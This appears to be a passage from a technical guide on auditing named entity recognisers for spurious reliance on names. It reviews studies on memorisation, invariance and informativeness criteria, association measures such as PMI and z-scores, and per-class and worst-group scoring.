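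BERT can also fail to predict a whole class when it has too few training examples. Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the training sentences that contained locations or miscellaneous names, and found that BERT needed about 25 examples of a class to predict it at all. Performance levelled off at around 100 examples.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer a reason why an overparameterised model, which has enough parameters to fit every training example, would memorise exceptions when a better rule exists. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blonde men, and gave extra weight to the rare combinations of hair colour and gender. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst combination. For networks large enough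 to fit all the training data, that error exceeded 60%, although the average error fell.

They argue that this happens because training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. They prove a version of this for a linear classifier, where each memorised example adds to the size of the weights and training leads to the solution with the smallest weights. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that relies on the intended evidence has to memorise every example in which that evidence is unclear, whatever its group.

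For "Chinese", a rule based on the name leaves 20 of the 588 mentions to memorise. A rule based on context would leave 59 if the context were unclear in 10% of the mentions. It would leave fewer than the name rule only if the context were unclear in fewer than 3.4% of them. For "Gardens", the threshold is 13%. A real tagger can combine name and context, so these figures indicate only which rule training tends to favour.

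### Retraining a recogniser on replaced names

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, directly tested how names affect training. They replaced the names in ACE 2005 with random strings of words and retrained BERT-CRF, a tagger that adds to BERT a layer that scores whole sequences of labels. ACE 2005 has seven entity types, and its labels apply to pronouns and descriptions such as "the president" as well as proper names. The training set has 18,739 mentions, and 58.4% of the 2,314 test mentions also appear in it.

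One version of the data replaced each name with a fixed string, the same in training and test, so every "Putin" might become "the united". The tagger could still memorise names but could no longer use their form, such as a first name followed by a surname. Another version gave every mention its own string, so one "Putin" became "the united" and another "which girl", and only the context was informative.

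| Data | F1, all mentions | Precision, seen names | Recall, seen names | Precision, unseen names | Recall, unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.76 | 83.37 | 89.08 | 72.97 | 79.11 |
| One string per name | 62.28 | 82.47 | 76.31 | 38.29 | 46.72 |
| One string per mention | 51.58 | – | – | 49.40 | 54.01 |

With one string per name, precision on seen names hardly changed, so the tagger had memorised even meaningless strings. On unseen names, precision fell by almost half. F1 fell more on weapons than on persons. On persons, it fell from 86.31 to 73.41 with one string per name and to 61.78 with one string per mention. On weapons, it fell from 74.70 to 33.33 and 9.38, respectively.

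The best evidence about training comes from names the tagger had not seen. In both altered versions of the data, these names are random strings, so the tagger could use only the context. It did better on them after training on the version in which no string repeated than on the version in which strings did, with precision of 49.40 against 38.29 and recall of 54.01 against 46.72. The improvement appears in all four entity types for which Lin and colleagues give separate figures. They conclude that repeated names lead a model to memorise them and neglect the context.

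The two sets of unseen mentions probably differ, which weakens the comparison. With one string per name, the unseen mentions are those whose name does not occur in training, about 42% of the total. With one string per mention, nearly every test mention is unseen, and the precision and recall in the last row of the table accordingly give an F1 of 51.6, the same as for the whole test set. This larger set includes mentions that were originally pronouns or common names, whose contexts may be easier, so some of the improvement could come from easier test cases. Scoring both taggers on the same mentions would rule this out.

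Another of their experiments suggests that a tagger mainly learns more names from extra training data. They kept only some of the training sentences and filled copies of them with the names from the rest. Keeping more than 30% of the sentences barely improved scores for persons, organisations and geopolitical entities.

Lin and colleagues also trained a tagger on unaltered Wikipedia sentences about films, television series, songs and books, whose titles can be almost any phrase. Only 27% of the test mentions occurred in the training data. Precision fell from 87.44 on seen titles to 66.59 on unseen ones, and recall fell from 86.30 to 71.13.

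### When imbalance helps

The large gradient from exceptions could also push a model towards the correct rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found this in small transformers, the type of network BERT is. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the model had to decide whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, and tested the models on sequences in which it was always wrong. They ran each setting 30 times and counted a run as a success if it reached 100% accuracy on that test at any check during training.

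| Transformer | Shortcut right in 50% | In 70% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

An attention head is a component that determines which parts of the input the model combines. The larger models succeeded more often as the data became more uneven. This goes against the usual advice to balance the data, which Sagawa and colleagues supported with their image experiments.

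Chou and Hoang's explanation also starts from the fading gradient. When the shortcut is right in 90% of examples, a model quickly fits those examples and their gradient almost vanishes. If the total pulls of the two groups balance, as in the "Chinese" calculation, each exception pulls nine times as hard as each ordinary example. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head model and averaged 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head model. With balanced data, it was about 1 in both models.

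In the successful two-layer runs, attention then moved away from the largest number and the model learned the sum. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the model build the correct rule while the first still holds the shortcut, whereas in a one-layer model the rule and the shortcut would compete for the same parameters. Their measurements are correlational, and they did not intervene on the gradients to test this explanation.

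Some of their other results limit how far the finding extends. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in all ten runs even with balanced data, so this easier task did not require imbalance. In one task with three labels, a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 runs with the most uneven data reached perfect accuracy, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

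The number task differs from language in ways that matter for the explanation. The sum always determines the answer, whereas a sentence may leave the type of a name unclear. Partial evidence is also useless in the number task, because leaving out one number makes the answer a guess. In a sentence, a single word such as "speaks" can suggest that "Chinese" is a language, so a tagger may start learning from context without a strong push from exceptions. The models in the number task also trained from scratch for 15,000 passes through the data, far more than is usual when adapting BERT. Even their most uneven training set contained about 1,600 exceptions to a single shortcut, while "Gardens" has two exceptions, which a network the size of BERT can memorise.

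## Deciding whether a name is fair evidence for a label

In "James won the league", an example from Ghaddar and colleagues, the winner could be a person or a team, and only the name shows that it is a person. A recogniser should rely on the name here, but not when the rest of the sentence shows that "Obama" is the city in Fukui Prefecture. An auditor needs a way to tell these cases apart before counting errors.

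Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined how 287 papers use the word. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other, but only 4% of the papers relied on causation. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was not one a person would use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

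The word can also make it unclear whether a claim is about the data or the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a pattern in the data a spurious correlation, and a model's reliance on that pattern a shortcut. The 13 to 2 split for "Gardens" is a pattern in the data, and we have to check a model's predictions to find out whether the model relies on it.

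### Does the association hold where the model will be used?

One criterion is instability, which counts an association as spurious if it does not hold in the text the model will process. The link between "Philadelphia" and the organisation label holds in sports reports but not in business news, so the criterion rightly rejects it for a model that will process business news. It accepts the link between "James" and the person label, because "James" usually refers to a person in most kinds of English text.

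"Obama" is a harder case. American news nearly always uses the name for a person, so the association is stable there, but a recogniser that follows it will still mislabel the Japanese city on the rare occasion that the city is in the news. Instability describes an association across a body of text, so we can't use it to decide whether a model has mislabelled a name in a particular sentence.

The criterion also requires the auditor to say which text matters. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify this, and they point out that every correlation fails in some conceivable dataset. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, expects some associations to be less stable than others because the frequency of words and constructions tends to change from one kind of text to another, while the basic facts of a language mostly stay the same. How often "Philadelphia" means the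 team is one such frequency, so an auditor should expect it to change.

### Would the label survive a different name?

A second criterion is invariance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it as the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction. For example, a program that detects opinions should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". For a classifier $f$, a context $c$ and any two names $e$ and $e'$, the requirement is

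$$f(c,e)=f(c,e')$$

In the Obama sentence, the correct label is location whatever name comes before "is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture". In "James won the league", however, replacing "James" with "Arsenal" changes the correct label to organisation, and a recogniser that still chose "person" would be wrong. Ghaddar and colleagues raise this objection to the random replacements that Lin and colleagues used.

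To label "Philadelphia" as an organization in "Philadelphia won the league", a classifier needs the context to rule out the city and the name to rule out a person. Under the CoNLL-2003 rule for national teams, replacing "Philadelphia" with "Japan" would change the correct label to location.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a measure of how much a label depends on a word. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label $y$ would change if a random word that fits the context replaced the original. For a name, we can write it as

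$$\text{PN}(e,y\mid c)=P(\text{new label}\neq y\mid e,c,y)$$

In the Obama sentence, this probability is zero. In "James won the league", it is the share of plausible replacements that are not persons, so if 60% of them are teams, it is 0.6. Joshi and colleagues also average the probability over contexts to separate irrelevant words, such as a director's name in a film review, from necessary ones, such as "not". That average is of little use for names, because the same name can be irrelevant in one sentence and necessary in another.

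They argue that relying on a necessary word is wrong only if the model does not also use the other evidence it needs. In one experiment on the sentence pairs of MNLI, they erased information about a cue from RoBERTa's internal vectors. Accuracy fell sharply when the cue was the number of words the two sentences share, which often matters to the answer, but hardly changed when it was a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers had added. A recogniser that made no use of names would probably lose accuracy in the same way on sentences like the one about James.

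The two kinds of sentence therefore need opposite tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, in which a small change to the input should change the prediction. The Obama sentence suits an invariance test, and the James sentence suits a sensitivity test.

Invariance can also protect against instability. Veitch and colleagues prove, under certain causal assumptions, that the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant classifier for text in which only the non-causal association has changed. The proof assumes that overall label frequencies stay the same. It also applies to classifiers that are invariant on every input, and a recogniser cannot be invariant to names on every input.

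### Should a single word carry any information?

*Competency Problems* sets a much stricter standard. It argues that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should by itself give any information about the label. If $x$ is a word and there are $K$ labels, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{K}$$

for every label. The paper's example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and so would not judge by that word alone.

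For the four classes of CoNLL-2003, the standard would require "James" to be labelled a person, a location, an organisation and a miscellaneous name equally often. "James", "Obama" and "Philadelphia" all fail this standard, so it cannot separate fair evidence from misleading evidence. A recogniser trained on a dataset that met it could not learn from the labels that "James" is more likely to be a person than a team.

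The paper limits the claim in two ways. It accepts that using "amazing" makes sense if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, and rules it out only if the goal is to test understanding. It also exempts nearly deterministic cues. For example, a phrase starting with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have", so that strong correlation is not an artefact. The same exemption could apply to many personal names.

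Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words does not remove every misleading cue. For example, if the training data consists of "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing longer and longer combinations of words would fix this, but would eventually leave the model with nothing to learn.

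They also defend default interpretations. Without further context, the sensible answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" is the current president, even though the question could concern another year or a television series. Treating "James" as a person is a similar default. When the evidence is too weak, they would prefer a model to abstain or ask. They gave a RoBERTa classifier a sentence saying that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film was different from what they had expected. The sentence does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence.

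### Informativeness and invariance come apart

Eisenstein uses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show that a word can be informative about the label without affecting it, and vice versa.

In the first case, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of this tendency, and a fraction $(1+\alpha)/2$ of pizza reviews are positive. With $\alpha=0.6$, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" helps predict the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not make the review negative.

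In the other case, four kinds of sentence are equally common: "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so no word is informative on its own, even though changing either word in a sentence reverses its meaning.

Word counts can therefore identify an informative word, but deciding whether it should affect the label takes knowledge of the task. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on informative words that can be changed without changing the correct label. In his grammar, the topic of a review never affects its sentiment, so he can decide once for each part of a sentence whether it should affect the label. An auditor working with entity types has to make that decision separately for each sentence.

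| Sentence | Is the name's usual label unstable? | Would the correct label survive any other name? | Is the name informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James won the league" | Rarely | No | Yes |
| "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture" | Only in unusual text | Yes | Yes |
| "Philadelphia won the league" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The flight to Philadelphia leaves in two hours" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

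Invariance is the suitable criterion for entity types, provided the auditor applies it only where the context determines the label. Instability remains useful for predicting how often a misleading association will cause errors in a new kind of text.

### How often does the context settle the label?

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well recognisers do when given only a word or only its context. They trained one version of BERT on single words. To test context alone, they hid one word at a time from the ordinary version. The F1 scores count individual words, not whole names. The Wikipedia column gives scores for models trained on CoNLL-2003.

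| What BERT could see | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| Word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

On CoNLL-2003, the word was far more useful than the context, but on MUC-6 the two were almost equally useful. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the large gap on CoNLL-2003 to names that occur in both training and test data. This overlap cannot fully explain the gap, because about 64% of the name words in each test set also occur in the training data. Context is also more helpful in MUC-6, where a title such as "Mr." precedes 35% of the person names in the test set, compared with under 3% in CoNLL-2003.

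The context-only score may understate how much context can help, because this training didn't include hidden words for BERT. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 59.8 on CoNLL-2003 after training on context alone. Choosing the better of these two context-only systems' answers for each word would raise the score to 83.7. That is an upper limit, because it also counts lucky guesses.

Agarwal and colleagues also built an LSTM recogniser that multiplies its word vector and context vector by separate weights, called gates, then adds the results. Each gate sets how much of its vector gets through, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1.

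| Type of word and result | Average context gate | Average word gate |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a name, correct | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Part of a name, wrong | 0.906 | 0.651 |
| Not part of a name, correct | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Not part of a name, wrong | 0.900 | 0.613 |

They conclude that recognisers rely too much on the word. The gates suggest that correct predictions depend on the word, but they are weak evidence that this reliance causes the errors. If the recogniser went wrong by following misleading names, we would expect a high word gate on its errors, but the average is lower on errors than on correct predictions.

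A low context-only score could mean that the model reads context badly or that the context does not settle the answer. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues took 200 cases from CoNLL-2003 that the context-only LSTM had got wrong, hid the word in each, and asked three people to choose its type. The majority answer was right in 23.5% of cases and wrong in 55.5%, and the other 21% had no majority. In a sentence about a brawl, for example, people chose location for the hidden word after "restaurant owners in", but the word was "October".

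People who saw only the word were right on 132 of the same 200 cases (66%), though the choice of cases favours the word. In a separate set of 20 cases that the LSTM had got right, people who saw only the context were right on 17.

These results suggest that people could identify the type from the sentence alone for roughly 55% of the name words in the whole test set. The context-only LSTM correctly labelled 52.1% of those words, and the estimate assumes that people would be right on 85% of the words it labelled correctly and 23.5% of the rest. The estimate is loose because one sample was tiny and both included words that are not part of names. It still suggests that context does not determine the type for a large share of names in CoNLL-2003, and that relying on the name is reasonable in those cases.

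### A rule for counting errors

An auditor should count an error as spurious reliance only where the context determines the label and the prediction follows the name.

The auditor can check the context by hiding the name and asking several people who know the annotation rules to choose a label. The sentence qualifies only if they agree and their label is correct, since the majority was wrong in 111 of Agarwal and colleagues' 200 cases.

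A model can help find candidate sentences. Ghaddar and colleagues used a simple language model that was given a blank in place of the name. For the Obama sentence, it assigned a probability of 0.61 to location, 0.28 to organisation and 0.11 to person. A human reviewer then checked the selected sentences and removed those whose context did not determine the name's type.

A model can label a hidden name correctly even if the context does not determine the label. BERT was right in 49.3% of the cases where people had failed, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that it had seen similar contexts in training. Some of those contexts may be peculiar to the dataset, like the sports scores in CoNLL-2003, so a model can use context as a shortcut, as it can with names.

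To check whether a wrong prediction comes from the name, the auditor can see whether the name usually has that wrong label in the training data. If the name does not occur there, as with "Obama" in CoNLL-2003, the auditor can replace it with a name that is not strongly associated with any label. If the prediction then becomes correct, the original name probably caused the error.

By this rule, labelling the city of Obama as a person counts, and so does labelling "Philadelphia" as an organisation in the sentence about the flight. Labelling "James" as an organisation in "James won the league" is an error, but not one of this kind. Labelling "Philadelphia" as a location in "Philadelphia won the league" is a less clear case, because the context rules out a location but doesn't show whether the name refers to a person or a team. A strict count leaves such cases out, and an auditor who wants to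 include them should report them separately.

The rule also leaves out some errors that matter. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on rare personal names that differ by one letter from the name of something else. In "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", for example, "Adomite" is a real surname, while "adamite" is a mineral. The models' recall was 20 to 40% lower on such names than on common first names. The researchers chose contexts that fit both a person and a thing, and 204 volunteers recognised only 66% of a selection of names that the models often missed. These errors are not spurious reliance, because the context doesn't show which type is correct. But a program that removes personal details from documents would still expose the people whose names it missed, so the auditor should count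 those errors in the recall for persons.

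## Counting names and labels, and reading scores by class

A first audit requires only a labelled dataset and a tagger's ordinary test predictions. The auditor counts how often each name appears with each label and ranks the strongest links. The auditor then scores the predictions separately for seen and unseen names, for large and small classes, and for names that appear with their rarer label.

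### Tabulate the labels of each name

The count table has a row for each name and a column for each label. For the word "Chinese" in the OntoNotes training data, Nan and colleagues list four entries:

| Label | Count |
|---|---|
| Nationality, religious or political group | 568 |
| Not part of a name | 243 |
| Inside an organisation's name | 42 |
| Language | 20 |

A rule that uses only the name and always predicts "nationality" is right on 568 of the 588 mentions that are a nationality or a language (96.6%), but wrong on all 20 languages. Over all four entries, it is right on only 568 of 873 mentions (65%). The smaller total is suited to testing whether a tagger confuses nationalities with languages, and the larger one to measuring how well the word alone predicts the label. The list may be incomplete, because it has no entry for "Chinese" as the first word of an organisation's name.

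Labels that encode a word's position in a phrase can split the count for a single class. For the trigger "attack" in MAVEN, Nan and colleagues list 545 examples of Attack, 230 of no event, 32 of Terrorism as a single word and 12 of Terrorism as the last word of a phrase. An auditor should add the two Terrorism counts, which gives 44.

Few rows of the table need a close look. *HardEval* (Bernier-Colborne and Langlais, 2020) found that only 576 of the 25,055 distinct names in the OntoNotes training set occur with more than one label. But these names are frequent, accounting for 20,582 of the 81,828 mentions, or 25.2%. In CoNLL-2003, 132 such names account for 6.9% of mentions. A name that occurs once cannot have two labels in the table, so these figures understate how many names are ambiguous in the language.

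The auditor should read the sentences behind a small count before treating it as a real exception. In OntoNotes, Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala found "first" labelled as a person in "for the first time", and "interesting" labelled as a country or city. In at least four or five sections of the training set, mostly telephone transcripts, the labels were misaligned with the words. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala also changed some labels from nationality to language, for example on "Cantonese". Such an error moves an example from one cell of the table to another, and a handful of errors can matter when there are only 20 examples.

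### Rank the associations

Three measures turn the counts into a ranking. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a label's share among a name's examples with its share overall:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Local mutual information (LMI), the measure Du and colleagues used to rank words, is PMI multiplied by $p(x,y)$, the pair's share of all examples.

The z-statistic in *Competency Problems* measures how many standard errors separate the observed share $\hat p$ from an expected share $p_0$, given $n$ examples of the name:

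$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

"Gardens" is a location in 13 of 15 mentions. The corrections by Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala imply 1,512 locations among the 81,828 training mentions, a share of 0.0185. With that share as $p_0$ and natural logarithms, the three measures are:

$$\text{PMI}=\ln\frac{13/15}{0.0185}=3.85$$

$$\text{LMI}=\frac{13}{81{,}828}\times 3.85=0.00061$$

$$z=\frac{0.867-0.0185}{\sqrt{0.0185\times 0.9815/15}}=24.4$$

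The same calculation for "Chinese" requires the overall shares of languages and nationalities. The corrections imply 303 languages in the training set. For nationalities, the test set gives an estimate of 7.5%, based on the 842 that Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR*, count among its 11,265 mentions.

| Name and label | Examples | PMI | LMI × 10,000 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chinese", nationality | 568 of 588 | 2.56 | 178 | 82 |
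| "Chinese", language | 20 of 588 | 2.22 | 5.4 | 12 |
| "Gardens", location | 13 of 15 | 3.85 | 6.1 | 24 |
| Any name seen once, as a location | 1 of 1 | 3.99 | 0.5 | 7.3 |

PMI ranks a name seen once above both "Gardens" and "Chinese". Every name that occurs once as a location scores 3.99, and every name that occurs once as a language scores 5.60. A list sorted by PMI therefore begins with names for which the data has almost no evidence. To avoid this, researchers usually drop names below some minimum count, but *Competency Problems* objects that such cutoffs are arbitrary.

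LMI puts frequent pairs first, which suits an auditor who wants to find the links that affect the most predictions. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) used it to find two-word phrases linked to the "fake" label in collections of news claims. The top phrases included "barack obama" in one collection, and "bill gates" and "donald trump" in another. However, LMI has no natural threshold, and it can rank a weak link above a strong one because the name in the weak link is more common.

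The z-statistic does have a threshold, but the auditor must adjust it for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number. At a level of 0.01, with one test for each of the 25,055 names in OntoNotes, $z$ must exceed about 4.9. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like MNLI, *Competency Problems* found a very large number of words above the corresponding threshold. *CKBP v2* (2023) found 83 such words among 3,852 in a set of common-sense statements labelled plausible or implausible.

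Rare names can distort this measure too when the label is rare. The name seen once as a location has a $z$ of 7.3, well above the threshold, but the evidence is weak, since one random draw has a 0.0185 chance of being a location. The formula relies on a normal approximation that fails when $np_0$ is small. This problem is mostly avoided in SNLI, where the three labels are equally common and a single example gives a $z$ of only 1.4. *CKBP v2* ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times. For entity types as rare as languages, even 20 examples are too few for the approximation, and an exact binomial test is safer.

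The result also depends on the expected share, $p_0$. *Competency Problems* sets it to one divided by the number of labels, on the premise that no single word should be informative. With 18 entity types, $p_0$ would be 0.056, and "Chinese" would have a negative association with language ($z=-2.3$). If $p_0$ is instead the actual share of languages, the association is positive ($z=12$). Neither sign shows which label a tagger will choose for "Chinese", and the counts of 568 and 20 are a better guide.

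*Competency Problems* tested whether a model trained on SNLI had learned such links by giving it one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence. For each label, the researchers compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. On RTE, a similar dataset with far fewer examples, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that these inputs are unnatural. A model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

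### Score seen and unseen names separately

A tagger can use a memorized name only for test names that appear in its training data, so the next number to find is the overlap between training and test data. In the ACE 2005 data that Lin and colleagues used, the overlap is 58.4% of mentions. Agarwal and colleagues report that the CoNLL-2003 training data contains 64.60% of the name words in the CoNLL-2003 test set and 41.55% of those in WikiGold, a set of labelled Wikipedia articles.

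These percentages use different units: Lin and colleagues counted whole mentions, and Agarwal and colleagues counted single words. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais counted whole names in CoNLL-2003 and found an overlap of 54%, about ten points lower than for words. If the training data contains "Santa Barbara" but not "Santa Fe", "Santa" is a seen word but "Santa Fe" is an unseen name. An audit should state which unit it uses and whether a name counts as seen when it occurred only with another label.

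A lookup table can measure how well a classifier would do by memorizing words alone. Agarwal and colleagues gave each test word its most frequent label in the CoNLL-2003 training data and marked new words as not part of a name. This table correctly labeled 56.6% of the name words in CoNLL-2003 and 28.5% of those in WikiGold. Dividing these figures by the share of name words seen in training shows that the table was right on about 88% of the seen name words in CoNLL-2003 but only 69% in WikiGold. So a smaller share of the name words in WikiGold's Wikipedia articles appeared in the training data, and those that did more often had a label other than their usual one.

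After measuring the overlap, the auditor scores the two groups separately. The BERT tagger that Lin and colleagues trained on the original ACE 2005 data did about ten points worse on unseen mentions overall, but the gap varied by type:

| Type | Precision, seen | Precision, unseen | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 88.0 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 85.2 |
| Organisation | 73.5 | 72.8 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
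| Country or city | 79.6 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 77.2 |
| Facility | 65.9 | 65.7 | 86.1 | 65.7 |

Only the person class shows a large gap in precision. This may have little to do with memorized names, because ACE 2005 also labels pronouns. A word such as "he" is certain to appear in the training data and is easy to label as a person.

A gap in scores between seen and unseen names shows that familiar names help the tagger, but it is not a good measure of wrong links. A name that never occurred in training has no usual label to mislead the tagger, so the errors relevant to this audit are all among the seen names. These errors are easy to miss because a tagger that makes them can still score well. If "Chinese" had the same split of labels in the test set as in the training set, a rule that always labels it a nationality would score 96.6% on that name.

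### Score by class size

Suppose a test set contains 600 people, 380 organisations and 20 laws. A tagger finds every mention and labels most of them correctly, but it labels 18 of the 20 laws as organisations.

| True type | Labelled person | Labelled organisation | Labelled law | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 590 | 10 | 0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Organisation | 10 | 370 | 0 | 97.4 | 95.1 |
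| Law | 0 | 18 | 2 | 10.0 | 18.2 |

The tagger labels 962 of the 1,000 mentions correctly, so its micro F1 is 96.2. Its macro F1 is 70.5 and its mean recall is 68.6. Even the last two averages hide how badly it does on laws, so an audit should list each class's score separately, with its number of training and test examples.

With many classes, researchers often group them by size instead. In Nan and colleagues' results for event detection on ACE 2005, an existing model design had macro F1 scores of 71.6 on head classes, 56.0 on the middle group and 41.7 on tail classes. Their introduction attributes the same head and tail scores to an entity recogniser, so it probably describes the wrong task. For entity recognition on OntoNotes, the gap between head and tail classes was half as large.

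Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, give F1 scores by type for three widely used entity recognition tools, all trained on OntoNotes. On the four most frequent types, the scores ranged from 85.5 to 95.6. On the four least frequent, they were much lower and varied more between tools:

| Type | Stanza | spaCy | Spark NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 60.6 | 74.4 | 60.6 |
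| Law | 64.8 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| Event | 65.0 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| Product | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.1 |

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that the rare types may need more training examples, or may be harder to label, even for people. The second explanation has some support in the OntoNotes guidelines, which Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala note list named battles and attacks as events but leave other cases open. In "Columbia disaster", the annotators labelled "Columbia" as a product and left "disaster" unlabelled. A tagger that marks the whole phrase as an event gets no credit, even though that answer is reasonable.

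Unclear boundaries have a similar effect on languages. The annotators sometimes included the word "language" in the name, as in "the Arabic language", and sometimes left it out. A tagger that recognises the language but marks different boundaries gets no credit for the name. After Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected such cases and other errors, F1 on languages changed by −0.5 to +6.7 points across four models. To separate boundary errors from confusion over types, an auditor can take the names whose boundaries the tagger marked correctly and count how often it also got the type right.

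Any of these problems can produce the same class score as a misleading name. In the example with laws, the tagger chose organisation in all 18 errors. A tagger that chooses a common class whenever it is unsure, whatever the name, could make the same errors.

### Score minority cells

To look for misleading names, the auditor needs to group the test mentions by whether each name carries its usual training label. *HardEval* does this for single words. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais looked up each test word's most frequent label in the training data and measured errors separately where the correct label was different. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT mislabelled:

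| Group of test words | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 6 | 8 |
| Usually one type of name, here another type | 18 | 18 |
| Usually not part of a name, here part of one | 29 | 21 |
| Usually part of a name, here not | 50 | 37 |

The error rate over all words was about 2 to 3%. Words with an unusual label made up 4.9% of the OntoNotes test set but accounted for 55.5% of BERT's errors. They were also harder to label correctly than new words.

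The row for words that change from one type to another is closest to the "Chinese" problem. BERT labeled 82% of these words correctly, so it usually overcame the majority label from training. Some of the words are also poor examples of misleading names. In "British Airways", "British" counts as changing type because the word is usually a nationality, but the full name is familiar and clear.

Tu and Lignos sort whole names into groups, one of which contains names that occurred in training only with other types. For example, "Newcastle" is a city in training and a football club in the test. In a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, this group has 85 mentions. BERT found 85.3% of them and Flair, an older type of tagger, found 78.5%, although Flair had higher recall across all mentions (93.7% against 92.4%). Tu and Lignos report only recall because it is unclear which of a tagger's false positives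 belong to such a group.

With so few mentions, each score needs a confidence interval. Wilson's formula works well for small groups. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ mentions, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If we treat each average as the result of one run, the intervals are 76 to 91% for BERT and 69 to 86% for Flair. They overlap, so BERT's lead is uncertain. Comparing the two taggers' answers on each mention would be more sensitive.

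Tail classes make the problem worse. The OntoNotes test set has 22 language mentions, and 12 of them consist of words that also appear in the test set with another type. Across all types, only 7.7% of mentions are ambiguous in this way. Suppose a tagger gets 8 of these 12 mentions right, and 9 of the other 10. The scores are 67% and 90%, but their confidence intervals overlap, running from 39 to 86% and from 60 to 98%. An auditor would want to know about a 23-point difference within one class, but this test set has too few language mentions to establish it.

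Cross-validation provides more test cases. The auditor divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. That would yield predictions for all 20 mentions of "Chinese" as a language. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais recommend several random divisions partly because researchers who inspect the hard cases in a standard test set could use what they learn to raise their scores on it.

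The formula does not account for the dependence between mentions from the same article. In the CoNLL-2003 training data, "Santa" is usually part of a location. In the test set, the short form "Santa Fe" occurs 18 times, and the annotators labelled 16 of these as an organisation, a mining company. A tagger that mistakes this company for a location could make 16 errors from that one confusion. Counting each name once, or resampling whole articles to compute the interval, gives a fairer estimate.

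Research on spurious correlations often summarises such groups by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group:

$$\min_g \frac{\text{correct predictions in } g}{\text{examples in } g}$$

Sagawa and colleagues grouped photographs by the four combinations of hair colour and gender. In entity recognition, each pair of name and label could be a group. The worst group for the name-only rule would then be "Chinese" as a language, with an accuracy of zero.

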